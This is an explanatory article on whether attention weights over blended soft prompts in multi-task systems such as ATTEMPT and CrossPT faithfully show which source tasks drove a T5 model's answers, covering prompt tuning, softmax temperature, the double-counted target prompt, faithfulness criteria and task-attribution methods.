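# Do attention weights over soft prompts show which training tasks drove a multi-task model's output?

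## Soft prompts, source tasks and attention weights

A soft prompt is a short block of learned numbers that steers a language model toward a particular task. Researchers train the block on examples of the task and place it before the model's input, without changing the model itself. One model can then serve dozens of tasks, each with its own prompt. Some systems blend the prompts of several training tasks into a new mixture for each input. A small network, the attention module, sets the proportions by giving each prompt a weight between 0 and 1.

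Reading attention weights as a breakdown of where an answer came from can be misleading, even when the system performs well. Each weight belongs to a named task, so this reading might attribute an answer two thirds to sentiment analysis, a quarter to paraphrase detection and the rest to logic. *ATTEMPT* (Asai, Salehi and colleagues, 2022) presents a system of this sort and offers its weights as an aid to interpretation. Judging the reading requires knowing what the weights multiply and what happens to the product afterwards.

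### What a language model computes

A language model is a mathematical function that takes vectors (lists of numbers) and returns probabilities. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up one vector for each, so a sentence of twelve tokens becomes a table with twelve rows. The function turns this table into a probability for every token that could come next. For a longer answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which works this way and is the design behind nearly all current language models.

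The result depends on the input and on the model's parameters, the numbers set during its original training. (Engineers also call these numbers weights, but that term could be confused with attention weights here.) Much of the research on blended prompts uses T5-base, a Google transformer with 220 million parameters.

Question answering and sentence classification both fit this format. For example, one item in a dataset of yes/no questions includes a passage about Barq's root beer, which the Coca-Cola Company bottles, and asks whether the drink is a Pepsi product. The passage and question together form the input X, and the correct output Y is "No". The model computes Pr(Y | X), the probability of that output given that input. If it assigns 0.9 to "No" and 0.1 to "Yes", its answer is "No".

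### Prompt tuning

With the parameters fixed, only a change to the input vectors can change the output. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) presents a method that freezes the model, puts m extra vectors in front of the input, and trains only those vectors. If each vector has d numbers, the soft prompt P is a table with m rows and d columns. The model now computes Pr(Y | [P; X]), where [P; X] means the rows of P followed by the rows of the input.

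Training starts from an initial P, such as the vectors of common words. The software runs the frozen model on a few training examples and works out whether slightly increasing each number in P would raise or lower the probability of the right answers. It then adjusts all the numbers slightly to make the right answers more probable, and repeats the process, 30,000 times in the original experiments.

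The default prompt length in that work is m = 100 vectors, and each vector in T5-base has d = 768 numbers. Such a prompt holds 76,800 numbers, about one for every 2,900 parameters in the model. On the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, prompts of this kind did as well as retraining the entire model. On smaller models they did worse, sometimes much worse, which is one reason people looked for ways to get better prompts.

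Lester and colleagues contrast their method with adapters, which are small extra layers added to a model. An adapter changes the function the model computes by rewriting the vectors partway through the computation. A soft prompt leaves that function unchanged and adds extra rows to its input, so it affects the output only through the frozen model's processing of those rows together with the text.

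A soft prompt can't be read like ordinary text, because its rows need not match the vectors of any real words. Lester and colleagues looked up the words nearest to the rows and found some sensible clusters. In a prompt for the yes/no dataset, many rows were close to "science", "technology" and "engineering", and about a fifth of the questions in that dataset concern nature or science. As sequences, though, the prompts made little sense. The difficulty of interpreting prompts directly is part of the appeal of a system that attaches a number to each one.

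### Source tasks and target tasks

Many tasks have few examples for training a soft prompt. RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, has about 2,500. In a comparison by Asai and colleagues, ordinary prompt tuning of T5-base got 54.7% of RTE's examples right, hardly better than guessing between the two possible answers. Some tasks have hundreds of thousands of examples, and part of what a prompt learns from them also helps on tasks with fewer. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) uses the usual terms, in which a source task has abundant labelled data and a target task is the new one, usually with little. A source prompt is the soft prompt trained on a source task, and a target prompt is the one trained for the target task.

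The same dozen datasets recur in this work. Several appear in the public test collections *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) and *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). ATTEMPT draws its source prompts from the first six datasets in the table and uses the other six only as targets.

| Dataset | What the model has to do | Training examples (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Entailment: say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 393,000 |
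| QNLI | Say whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 105,000 |
| QQP | Paraphrase: say whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment: say whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 |
| SQuAD | Reading: find the words in a Wikipedia paragraph that answer a question | 88,000 |
| ReCoRD | Reading: supply the missing name in a statement about a news article | 101,000 |
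| RTE | Entailment: say whether one sentence follows from another or not | 2,500 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 9,400 |
| PAWS | Paraphrase: say whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same | 49,000 (Wikipedia part) |
| Yelp | Sentiment: say whether a customer review is positive or negative | 560,000 |
| NewsQA | Reading: find the words in a CNN article that answer a question | 74,000 |
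| WinoGrande | Common sense: choose which of two names fits a blank | 41,000 |

RTE tests entailment, or whether one statement follows from another. One item reports that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer, and proposes that Christopher Reeve had an accident. He did have one, but this does not follow from the report, so the correct label is "not entailment". *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is hard because it includes pairs with the same words but different meanings, such as flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. In a typical problem from *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, and the model must fill in who had less time to get ready for school. *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) contains over 100,000 questions written by crowdworkers, with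 answers drawn from the text of the articles. ATTEMPT trains on a smaller version of NewsQA.

Some of the datasets are closely related. SST-2 and Yelp both cover sentiment classification, on different kinds of review, and QQP and PAWS cover paraphrase detection on different kinds of sentence. QNLI is a reworking of SQuAD that pairs each question with single sentences from the accompanying paragraph. This overlap complicates crediting an answer to one source task, because a related task may have taught the model much the same thing.

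Vu, Lester and colleagues (2021) showed in *SPoT* how much a source prompt can help. They trained a prompt on source tasks and then used it as the starting point for the target prompt. With T5-base, the average SuperGLUE score rose from 63.1 under the original prompt-tuning recipe to 73.2. Part of that 10.1-point gain came from longer training. Ordinary prompt tuning with the longer schedule reached 66.6, which leaves 6.6 points for the transfer itself.

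Scores depended heavily on the source. A prompt from MNLI alone gave 72.6, one from a mixture of 56 datasets gave 67.9, and one from translation tasks gave 65.3, which was worse than no transfer. Vu and colleagues attribute such results to interference, where doing well on a source task hurts the target task. To choose sources, they searched through candidates and also tried to predict good ones from the similarity between prompts. In a blending system, the attention module selects the sources, and it is trained along with the target prompt.

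### Attention as a weighted sum

Attention mixes vectors in proportions that the system computes as it runs. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) devised it for translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, as a soft search for the parts of the original sentence that are relevant to the next word of the translation. "Soft" means that the system uses every part in unequal amounts instead of choosing one.

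The computation begins with scores. Each candidate vector gets a number, positive or negative, for how well it matches whatever the system is working on. In transformers the score comes from a dot product: multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights. For candidates with scores s₁ to sₙ, the weight of candidate i is

aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)), where e is about 2.718.

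If three candidates have scores 2, 1 and 0, the powers of e are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each power by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax weights are always positive and sum to one. The last step multiplies each candidate by its weight and adds the results. If the candidates are the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the mixture is roughly (0.76, 0.33).

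A softmax weight is a share of a total, so it depends on the other candidates' scores as well as the candidate's own. Adding a fourth candidate with a score of 2 lowers the original top candidate's weight from 0.67 to 0.40, although its own score has not changed. No candidate's weight is zero, because e raised to any power is positive.

Designers can also sharpen or flatten the weights by dividing all the scores by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. *CrossPT* (Pouramini and Faili, 2025), a recent blending method, sets the temperature to one divided by the number of source prompts. With three source prompts, the temperature is one third, and scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce weights of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. So the same scores can look like a mild preference or near-total reliance on one candidate, depending on the temperature the designer picked.

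### Attention over words and attention over prompts

In every layer of a transformer, attention turns the vector at each position in the text into a weighted mixture of information from other positions. Each layer does this several times in parallel with separate sets of weights; the original transformer used eight. These weights apply to tokens (roughly, words) and are internal to the language model.

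Researchers have argued for years over whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) opens with a typical example from a type of network older than the transformer, a negative film review with each word shaded according to its weight. The word "waste" stands out, and a reader naturally concludes that it produced the model's verdict.

In a prompt-blending system, the attention module sits outside the language model and gives each soft prompt a single weight, which multiplies all 76,800 numbers in that prompt. The system adds the weighted prompts together into a block the same size as any one of them, called the instance prompt when the system makes a new one for each input. It puts this block in front of the text, and the frozen model then processes both with its own attention and other layers. ATTEMPT has six source prompts and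 one target prompt, so it needs only seven prompt weights per input, each labelled with a dataset's name. Pouramini and Faili instead compute one set of weights per target task. They display the weights as heatmaps and say the module gives higher weights to the source prompts most relevant to the target task.

Findings about attention weights over words do not automatically apply to soft prompts. Someone can read a word in the input, delete it and run the model again. A source prompt, however, is an unreadable block of vectors that represents a whole course of training, sometimes on hundreds of thousands of examples. Its weight could accurately give its share of the blended prompt and still not be faithful, meaning that it might not correctly show what the output depended on.

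Suppose a system receives a restaurant review from Yelp. The attention module gives a weight of 0.67 to the SST-2 prompt, 0.24 to the QQP prompt and 0.09 to the MNLI prompt, and the frozen model answers "positive". Does the large weight on the SST-2 prompt mean that the SST-2 task drove the answer?

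## The claim that the weights show which tasks affect a decision

In the abstract of the first version of their paper, from May 2022, Asai and colleagues presented ATTEMPT as interpretable because it shows which source tasks affect the model's final decision on a target task. The version published that December is more cautious. Judging either wording requires knowing how the system turns a text into weights and the weights into a prompt. In particular, the published chart of weights leaves out some of the numbers that multiply the prompts.

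### Two stages of training

Asai and colleagues' code repository divides training into two stages. The first uses ordinary prompt tuning to train a separate prompt on each of MNLI, QNLI, QQP, SST-2, SQuAD and ReCoRD, with T5-base frozen. The software goes through each dataset five times and keeps the version of the prompt that scored best on held-out examples. The six resulting source prompts stay fixed after that.

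A weight labelled "SST-2" therefore multiplies a block of numbers produced by one training run from one random starting point. Another run on the same film reviews would have produced a different block under the same label.

For a target task such as Yelp, the second stage adds a target prompt of the same size and an attention module. The target prompt starts as a copy of the MNLI source prompt, or of the SQuAD prompt if the target task is question answering. Asai and colleagues found this more stable than a random start. They also train the attention module on the source tasks before training it on the target task. They do this separately for two groups of source tasks, because SQuAD and ReCoRD have much longer texts than the other four. The module for a task like Yelp or PAWS is first trained on MNLI, SST-2, QQP and QNLI.

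Training then proceeds as in prompt tuning, except that each example gets its own instance prompt and the software adjusts the attention module as well as the target prompt. T5 and the six source prompts stay fixed. Training rewards only right answers, so it does not penalize attention weights that misrepresent the influence of the source tasks as long as the answers are good.

Asai and colleagues also train a multi-task version, in which several target tasks share one attention module but each keeps its own target prompt. In the single-task version, each target task has its own module.

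### From a text to seven weights

The attention module has to compare a text of any length with prompts of 100 rows. It first reduces each of them to a single row by max pooling, which means taking the largest number in every column. If a text had three tokens and each vector had only two numbers, the table might be

(0.2, −1.0), (0.9, 0.3), (−0.4, 0.5),

and max pooling would turn it into (0.9, 0.5). Call the pooled text X̂ and the pooled version of prompt j P̂ⱼ. With T5-base, each of these has 768 numbers.

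The pooled text then passes through a small network, while the pooled prompts skip it:

- H_down = W_down X̂. This is the down-projection. The table W_down turns 768 numbers into 100, each of them a weighted sum of the originals.
- H_up = W_up SiLU(H_down). SiLU replaces every number x with x / (1 + e^(−x)), so that 2 becomes about 1.76 and −2 becomes about −0.24. Without a step of this kind, the two tables would collapse into a single weighted sum. The up-projection W_up then turns the 100 numbers back into 768.
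- H_out = LayerNorm(H_up). Layer normalization subtracts the average of the 768 numbers from each of them and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps them in a steady range. It then multiplies each by a learned factor and adds a learned offset.

The network is small. Its two tables hold 153,600 parameters and its layer normalization 1,536. Adding the target prompt's 76,800 gives 231,936, which matches the 232,000 trained parameters per task that Asai and colleagues report for the single-task version. When the eight GLUE tasks share one network, the count drops to about 96,000 per task, or one for every 2,300 parameters in T5-base.

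The score of prompt j is the dot product of its pooled version with the network's output, sⱼ = P̂ⱼ · H_out. To continue with two numbers instead of 768, suppose the up-projection gives (3, 1). Their average is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so normalization gives (1, −1) if we ignore the learned factor and offset. Three prompts whose pooled versions are (2, 0), (1.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) then get scores of 2, 1 and 0.

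Softmax turns the scores into prompt weights. With t source prompts, the target prompt is number t + 1, and

aⱼ = e^(sⱼ/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + … + e^(sₜ₊₁/T)),

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the example gives the familiar 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 2 it gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

Equation 3 in the published paper misplaces the temperature, T. It divides each exponential by T, in both the numerator and the denominator, instead of dividing the score inside the exponent. T then cancels, so the temperature would have no effect on the weights. In the accompanying text and the first version of the paper, T scales the scores, so the formula above is almost certainly the intended one. Anyone who recomputed the weights from the printed equation would get the T = 1 values at every temperature, and could mistake a mild preference for a strong one or the reverse.

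All of this happens before the frozen model runs. The module scores the source prompts with a learned comparison of pooled numbers, without testing which one works best on the text. Training on the target task has to make that comparison useful.

### Texts that get the same weights

Two texts made up of the same tokens in different orders have the same X̂, the same prompt weights and the same instance prompt, which matters for any claim about single decisions. The rows of X are the vectors that T5 looks up for each token, and they carry no information about word order, which T5 adds later, in its attention layers. Max pooling ignores the order of the rows, because it takes the largest number in each column whichever row it is in.

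PAWS contains many such texts. For example, one pair might match "Flights from New York to Florida" with "Flights to Florida from New York", which means the same thing, and another might match it with "Flights from Florida to New York", which does not. Both pairs contain exactly the same words, so ATTEMPT must give them identical weights, perhaps with a large one on the QQP prompt, even though only the first pair is a paraphrase.

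If the system gets both pairs right, its two answers differ because of how the frozen model handled word order. The weights can't reflect that difference. They might still show something the two decisions have in common, for example that both relied on a skill that the QQP prompt brought in. But a weight of 0.67 on QQP doesn't explain why the model rejected the second pair, because the pair it accepted had the same weight.

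### The target prompt counts twice

The last step is the blend itself:

P_instance = P_target + a₁P₁ + … + aₜPₜ + aₜ₊₁P_target.

The target prompt appears at both ends. It enters once in full, whatever the input, and then again as one of the candidates that compete for weight. Collecting the two terms gives

P_instance = (1 + aₜ₊₁)P_target + a₁P₁ + … + aₜPₜ.

Suppose ATTEMPT had only two source prompts, SST-2 and QQP, and a target prompt for Yelp. Suppose a restaurant review gave these prompts scores of 2, 1 and 0, in that order.

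| Prompt | Weight as displayed | Coefficient in the blend | Share of all coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (source) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 33% |
| QQP (source) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 12% |
| Yelp (target) | 0.09 | 1.09 | 55% |
| Total | 1.00 | 2.00 | 100% |

The target prompt looks almost irrelevant in a chart of the weights, with 9% of the total. But it makes up more than half of the blend, and the SST-2 prompt makes up a third rather than the two thirds shown in the chart. Asai and colleagues say in the text that they display the target prompt's weight before adding 1, but this is easy to miss when looking at the chart.

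The same thing happens with any scores. The weights sum to one, so the coefficients always sum to two, and the target prompt's share is

(1 + aₜ₊₁) / 2.

A softmax weight is always above zero, so this share is always above one half, though it can get close to one half when the module puts nearly all the weight on the source prompts. The source prompts together get less than half, and a source prompt with a displayed weight of 0.8 gets 40%. If the module had no preference and gave each of seven prompts a weight of one seventh, the chart would be flat, but the target prompt would have eight times the coefficient of any source prompt.

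The chart also exaggerates differences between target tasks. Target prompts with displayed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 differ fourfold in the chart, but their coefficients in the blend are 1.8 and 1.2. The source prompts keep their proportions to one another, with SST-2 still at 0.67 and QQP at 0.24. So the chart shows that the blend contains more SST-2 than QQP, but not that it is mostly SST-2.

For the restaurant review, the target prompt was trained on Yelp, so the training task with the largest coefficient in the mixture is always the target task itself. A reader who looks only at the six source tasks to find which tasks drove the answer leaves out the target task.

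Pouramini and Faili, by contrast, add their target prompt (which they call a private prompt) only once, with its softmax weight, so the coefficients sum to one and the displayed weights are the ones used in the blend. Their description of a weight as the proportional contribution of a source prompt is therefore correct, at least as an account of how the prompts are blended. It would not be correct for ATTEMPT unless one recalculated the weights.

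### What the heat map contains

Asai and colleagues' evidence on interpretability is a heat map of the attention weights, with a row for each source prompt, a row for the target prompt and a column for each target task. In an early preprint, the heat map has twelve columns, including RTE, WinoGrande, PAWS and Yelp, and a colour scale marked from 0.2 to 0.8.

Some columns show pairings that a person would have chosen. The weight on SST-2 is large for Yelp, and the weight on QQP is large for PAWS. Asai and colleagues point out that each pair covers the same task in different domains. The module learned these pairings from only pooled numbers and a training signal from the target task, without the names of the tasks or datasets.

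This is evidence of something, but the module's earlier training on source tasks makes it a little harder to interpret. The module for Yelp had already trained on SST-2 before it was trained on any Yelp reviews. It could have learned then to favour the SST-2 prompt for texts full of words like "terrible" and "wonderful", and continued to do so on Yelp. In that case the large weight would show that Yelp reviews share vocabulary with film reviews, and would not necessarily reflect anything the module learned about how useful the SST-2 prompt is for Yelp.

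Other columns are harder to interpret. The weight on QQP is often large for MultiRC, a reading test in which a question can have several right answers, and for WNLI, a small dataset that tests what a pronoun refers to. Neither task seems to have much to do with paraphrase. Asai and colleagues suggest that the weights "may indicate underlying task similarities". That could be true, since deciding whether an answer matches a passage involves noticing when two pieces of text mean the same thing. But the same dark square would appear if the module gave QQP a large weight for some accidental reason, such as the size of the numbers in that prompt.

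WinoGrande and SciTail put large weights on the target prompt. Asai and colleagues think that these tasks may differ so much from the source tasks in format or domain that the module uses the source prompts less. This is plausible for WinoGrande, with its blanks and its two names. It is less convincing for SciTail, which is built from science exams but is an entailment task like MNLI. Yelp and SST-2 also differ in domain, yet the module still gave weight to the SST-2 prompt for Yelp. RTE, another entailment task, also has a low weight on MNLI, which Asai and colleagues attribute to the target prompt starting as a copy of the MNLI prompt.

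Each of these readings is reasonable, and the wording is tentative throughout. Together, though, they leave very little that could have counted against the weights. A large weight on an obviously related task is taken as confirmation that the module finds related tasks, a large weight on an apparently unrelated task is taken as a sign of a hidden relation, and a small weight on a related task is explained separately. Testing whether the weights track similarity would require deciding in advance which tasks are similar, using a measure that doesn't involve the module, and then counting how often the weights match.

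The columns also come from different networks, because the heat map shows the single-task version, in which each target task has its own separately trained attention module. Comparing the QQP square under PAWS with the lighter one under MultiRC therefore means comparing the outputs of two modules. All the weights within a column come from the same module.

### One column for thousands of decisions

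The claim in the first abstract concerns the model's decision, and ATTEMPT computes new weights for every input. But the heat map has only one column per task, so each column must summarize the weights for many inputs, for example by averaging them. The weights for individual inputs could differ greatly from that summary.

If the average SST-2 weight for Yelp is 0.65, the module might give every review a weight close to 0.65, or it might give 0.95 to the half that read like film reviews and 0.35 to the rest, which are mainly about parking and opening hours. The column would look the same in both cases. In the second case, a reader who applied the average to a complaint about parking would have the wrong weight for that review, regardless of what the weight means.

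There is some reason to expect the weights to vary between examples of the same task. In *Model ensemble instead of prompt fusion*, Peng, Xing and colleagues (2022) trained source prompts on the same six tasks as ATTEMPT. Their attention module, trained on a few labelled examples of the target task, mixes the model's outputs under the different source prompts instead of mixing the prompts. In a case study, the module weighted these outputs differently for different examples of one target task. The module differs from ATTEMPT's in what it reads and what it mixes, so the finding may not hold for ATTEMPT. But it shows that in a closely related design, a single column of weights per task can be a poor guide to individual examples.

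This gap is easy to close for ATTEMPT, because Asai and colleagues have released their source prompts, trained attention modules and target prompts. Anyone can use these to compute the seven weights for a particular review. Pouramini and Faili's method has a single set of weights per target task, so there are no separate weights for each review. Its weights could help to explain why a system is good or bad at a task as a whole, but they can't explain why it called one review positive and the next one negative.

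### Two wordings

The first version's abstract had a sentence about interpretability that the published abstract omits. The published abstract describes ATTEMPT as parameter-efficient and modular, meaning that users can add or remove source prompts, and does not mention which tasks affect a decision. The discussion of the heat map refers to related tasks and underlying similarities between tasks.

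The change is smaller than the abstracts alone suggest. An early preprint already discusses the heat map in nearly the same terms, including the remark about underlying similarities, so the more cautious reading did not replace a bolder analysis in the body of the paper. The published version also keeps the idea of interpretability. The word heads its paragraph on the weights, and its conclusion says that the method introduces "an interpretable and modular task transfer".

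The meaning of "interpretable" there is unclear. It could mean that people can see sensible patterns in the weights, as they can in the Yelp and PAWS columns, or it could mean the stronger claim in the first abstract. A reader who finds the published paper first may well assume the stronger meaning, because a heat map with task names down the side and dark squares seems to show which tasks mattered.

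### A strong claim and a weak claim

Two different claims are in play, and it helps to state them separately.

The strong claim is that, for a given input, the prompt weights show which source tasks caused the model's output, and that a larger weight means a larger effect.

The weak claim is that, over a target task's inputs, the attention module tends to give larger weights to source tasks similar to the target task.

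The first abstract makes the strong claim, or something close to it. Strictly, it says only that the method shows which tasks affect the decision. Inferring that a larger weight means a larger effect is a small further step, which readers of a heat map will probably take. "Decision on target tasks" could also mean a task's decisions on average. That claim would be easier to satisfy than one about every input, but it would still be a claim about causes.

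The weak claim is about how the module behaves, so the heat map is suitable evidence for it. The Yelp and PAWS results support the claim, the SciTail result counts somewhat against it, and the MultiRC and WNLI results are ambiguous until someone measures similarity independently. The heat map can't establish the strong claim, however high the weights are, because it records what the module did before the frozen model had processed anything. Whether the output would have been different without the SST-2 prompt depends on how the frozen model used the blended prompt.

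The weak claim can be true while the strong one is false. Suppose the module gives the SST-2 prompt a large weight for every customer review. Asai and colleagues trained the Yelp target prompt on up to 100,000 reviews, and it always enters the blend with a coefficient above one. The Yelp prompt alone might be enough for the model to label reviews correctly. Removing the SST-2 prompt would then change none of the answers, though its weight would still be a good sign that Yelp and SST-2 are alike.

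The reverse could also happen. A source prompt might improve the answers on a target task by getting T5 to reply with a single label instead of a stretch of text, even if the two tasks are about different things. If the module learned to give that prompt a large weight, the weight would indicate a cause of the output, but it would be a mistake to read it as a sign that the tasks are similar.

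## What "faithful" and "drove the output" mean

Two people could agree on every measurement of ATTEMPT and still disagree about the strong claim, because "drove the output" can mean two things. One might want to know what the trained model relies on, and the other what it would have answered without training on film reviews. They also need a standard for whether an explanation is faithful, because a heat map can look convincing without being accurate.

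### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation sounds sensible but doesn't match how the program reached its prediction, the judge may rely on it anyway, whereas an explanation that looked like nonsense would at least make the judge suspicious.

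A useful explanation can also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them that an answer was wrong. But the highlights would not show how the system reached its answers.

For this reason they want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by looking that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

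The large SST-2 weight for Yelp is probably the most plausible result in ATTEMPT's heat map, but its match with human expectations doesn't show that SST-2 drove the labels. Suppose two versions of the system give identical weights on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with an average of 0.65 on SST-2. Removing the SST-2 prompt changes 300 labels in one version and none in the other. The two heat maps would be equally convincing, but it would be wrong to say that SST-2 drove the labels in the second version.

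Jacovi and Goldberg also sort existing tests by their underlying assumptions, without necessarily endorsing those assumptions. One assumption is that similar decisions should have similar explanations and different decisions should have different ones. ATTEMPT's weights fail that test on PAWS items with the same words and opposite labels, though the model might still have relied on the same source tasks for both decisions. Another assumption is that the parts of an input contribute independently. Interpreting each square of a heat map by itself requires something like this assumption, and overlapping source prompts may violate it.

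An explanation simplifies, so on some inputs it will not match what the model did. If a single mismatch makes a method unfaithful, nearly every method will fail, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider that standard unproductive. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which could vary across models, tasks or kinds of input. For example, ATTEMPT's weights might be faithful for most Yelp reviews but for only about half of RTE items. Within Yelp, they might be faithful for reviews that read like film reviews but not for complaints about parking. Jacovi and Goldberg leave open how to measure the degree.

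### Agreement and validity

One way to measure it is to check predictions. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a language model built so that people can trace its output to named concepts. They define faithfulness relative to a set of interventions (changes that an experimenter makes to the model or its input) and a tolerance for error. An explanation that gives each part a score is faithful if it meets two conditions:

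- Agreement: the scores predict how much each intervention will change the output, to within the tolerance.
- Validity: the interventions put the model into states that its training prepared it to handle.

Agreement requires |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the observed change in the output's logit (the model's raw score for a word before softmax turns the scores into probabilities), Δ̂ is the change the explanation predicts, and ξ is the tolerance. Suppose an explanation attributes 2.0 of the logit for "positive" to the SST-2 prompt and 0.7 to the QQP prompt, and the tolerance is 0.5. If removing the SST-2 prompt lowers the logit by 1.8, the error is 0.2 and the explanation passes. If removing the QQP prompt changes nothing, the error is 0.7 and the explanation fails.

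An experimenter can't apply this test to prompt weights without first deciding what the weights predict about the output. A weight of 0.67 is a proportion, and it doesn't determine how far any logit should fall. One possible prediction is that removing a prompt with a larger weight changes the output more. This is roughly the strong claim, and an experimenter could score it by how often it holds, which fits with treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A stricter prediction is that the changes are proportional to the weights.

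Validity matters because a model's output may change when the input is unfamiliar, even if the part removed had little influence. This can happen when an experimenter replaces a word with a blank and the model was never trained on blanks. Madsen and colleagues train Steerling-8B on text with hidden words so that blanks are familiar to it. ATTEMPT's training never sets a source prompt's weight to exactly zero, so an experiment on it would have to choose the replacement for a removed prompt carefully.

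One argument for trusting prompt weights is that the system actually multiplies the prompts by them. Madsen and colleagues call this property nativeness and list it as a separate requirement from agreement. In Steerling-8B, the logit is a sum of one contribution per concept plus a remainder, so removing a concept's contribution lowers the logit by exactly that amount. ATTEMPT's weighted sum is part of T5's input, not its logit, so it doesn't have the same guarantee.

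The labels need checking too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Even if the concept's score perfectly predicted the effect of removing it, the label would still mislead. The label "SST-2" correctly identifies where a prompt came from, but reading it as "sentiment" adds a claim about what the prompt does.

### Three meanings of "this task drove the output"

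The statement that SST-2 drove a label could mean any of these:

- The attention module gave the SST-2 prompt a large weight.
- Removing the SST-2 prompt from the blend of the trained system changes the label. This is the prompt effect.
- Removing SST-2 from everything the system was trained on, and training again, changes the label. This is the training effect.

A prompt's weight can overstate or understate the prompt effect. Suppose the model gives a lukewarm review a 0.51 probability of being positive. The SST-2 prompt has a weight of 0.6, but removing it leaves the probability at 0.51, because the Yelp target prompt carries the same information. The QQP prompt has a weight of 0.05, but removing it lowers the probability to 0.49 and flips the label. That is a large effect if "output" means the label and a small one if it means the probability, so anyone measuring a prompt effect has to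 say which output they mean.

ATTEMPT offers a realistic case in which the attention weight and the training effect could differ. RTE has a low weight on MNLI, but its target prompt would have started from somewhere else without MNLI. The starting point can matter a lot. In a comparison by Asai and colleagues, SPoT, which starts from a transferred prompt, scored 69.8% on RTE, about 15 points more than ordinary prompt tuning. MNLI could therefore have a large training effect on RTE answers even if its weight is low.

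The prompt effect and the training effect can differ on Yelp. Training adjusts the target prompt while the SST-2 prompt is already in the blend, so removing the SST-2 prompt from the finished system might cause wrong answers. But if SST-2 had never been included, training could have put the same information into the target prompt. In the same comparison, ordinary prompt tuning, which uses no source tasks, got 95.1% of Yelp labels right, against 96.7% for ATTEMPT. The two methods differ in more than their source tasks, but the result suggests that Yelp's own examples are nearly sufficient.

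Which meaning matters depends on the purpose. The first ATTEMPT abstract is about what affects an existing system's decisions, which is closest to the prompt effect. Someone deciding whether to license or withdraw a dataset needs the training effect. They also have to decide how much to remove, because SST-2 could have influenced a Yelp label through its own prompt, through the attention module's earlier training, or through similar film reviews in the text Google used to train T5.

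### Measuring what a training task contributes

Task attribution measures how much each training task contributed to a model's behaviour. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) represents each selection from K training tasks as a vector s of zeros and ones. With ATTEMPT's source tasks in the order MNLI, QNLI, QQP, SST-2, SQuAD and ReCoRD, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) means training on all six and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1) means leaving out SST-2. F(s) is the average loss on the target task after training on that selection. Loss measures error, so lower is better.

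The leave-one-out score of task k is

F(all tasks) − F(all tasks except k).

If the loss is 0.20 with all six tasks and 0.26 without SST-2, SST-2's score is −0.06. A negative score means the task helped, because including it lowered the loss. If F were accuracy instead, a helpful task would have a positive score. Leave-one-out scores for K tasks take K + 1 training runs, or seven for ATTEMPT's six sources. That may be practical with small prompts, but not when each run trains a large model on hundreds of tasks.

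#### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how the target loss would change if a task counted very slightly less in training. They combine three things computed from the finished model: how the task's loss changes with the parameters, how much the rest of the training limits the parameters' movement, and how the target loss changes when the parameters move. The result is a slope, which can be extended to estimate the effect of removing the task altogether.

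Such an extension can be badly wrong. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter w and two training tasks, with losses (w − 1)² and (w − 3)². Training on both gives w = 2, and training on the first alone gives w = 1. If the target loss is (w − 1.5)², it is 0.25 in both cases, so leaving out the second task doesn't change it. But reducing that task's importance slightly moves w from 2 towards 1.5, which lowers the target loss. Extending the slope predicts that full removal would lower the loss by 0.5, to −0.25, which is impossible for a square.

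The usual derivation of influence functions also assumes that training finds the single best setting of the parameters, which neural networks rarely have. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that in practice influence functions can track a different quantity from leave-one-out retraining. It recommends defining the quantity of interest before choosing how to estimate it.

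#### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simple formula that predicts F(s) from s. To fit one, researchers train the real model on a number of random selections of tasks and record the results. A linear surrogate has the form

F(s) ≈ α + β₁s₁ + … + βₖsₖ,

so each task adds a fixed amount βₖ whatever else is present. Zhang and colleagues prove that these amounts are close to the influence functions when the tasks hardly interact. In a simple classification problem of this kind, where they removed single training examples, linear surrogates had a correlation of 0.98 with leave-one-out retraining and influence functions had one of 0.97.

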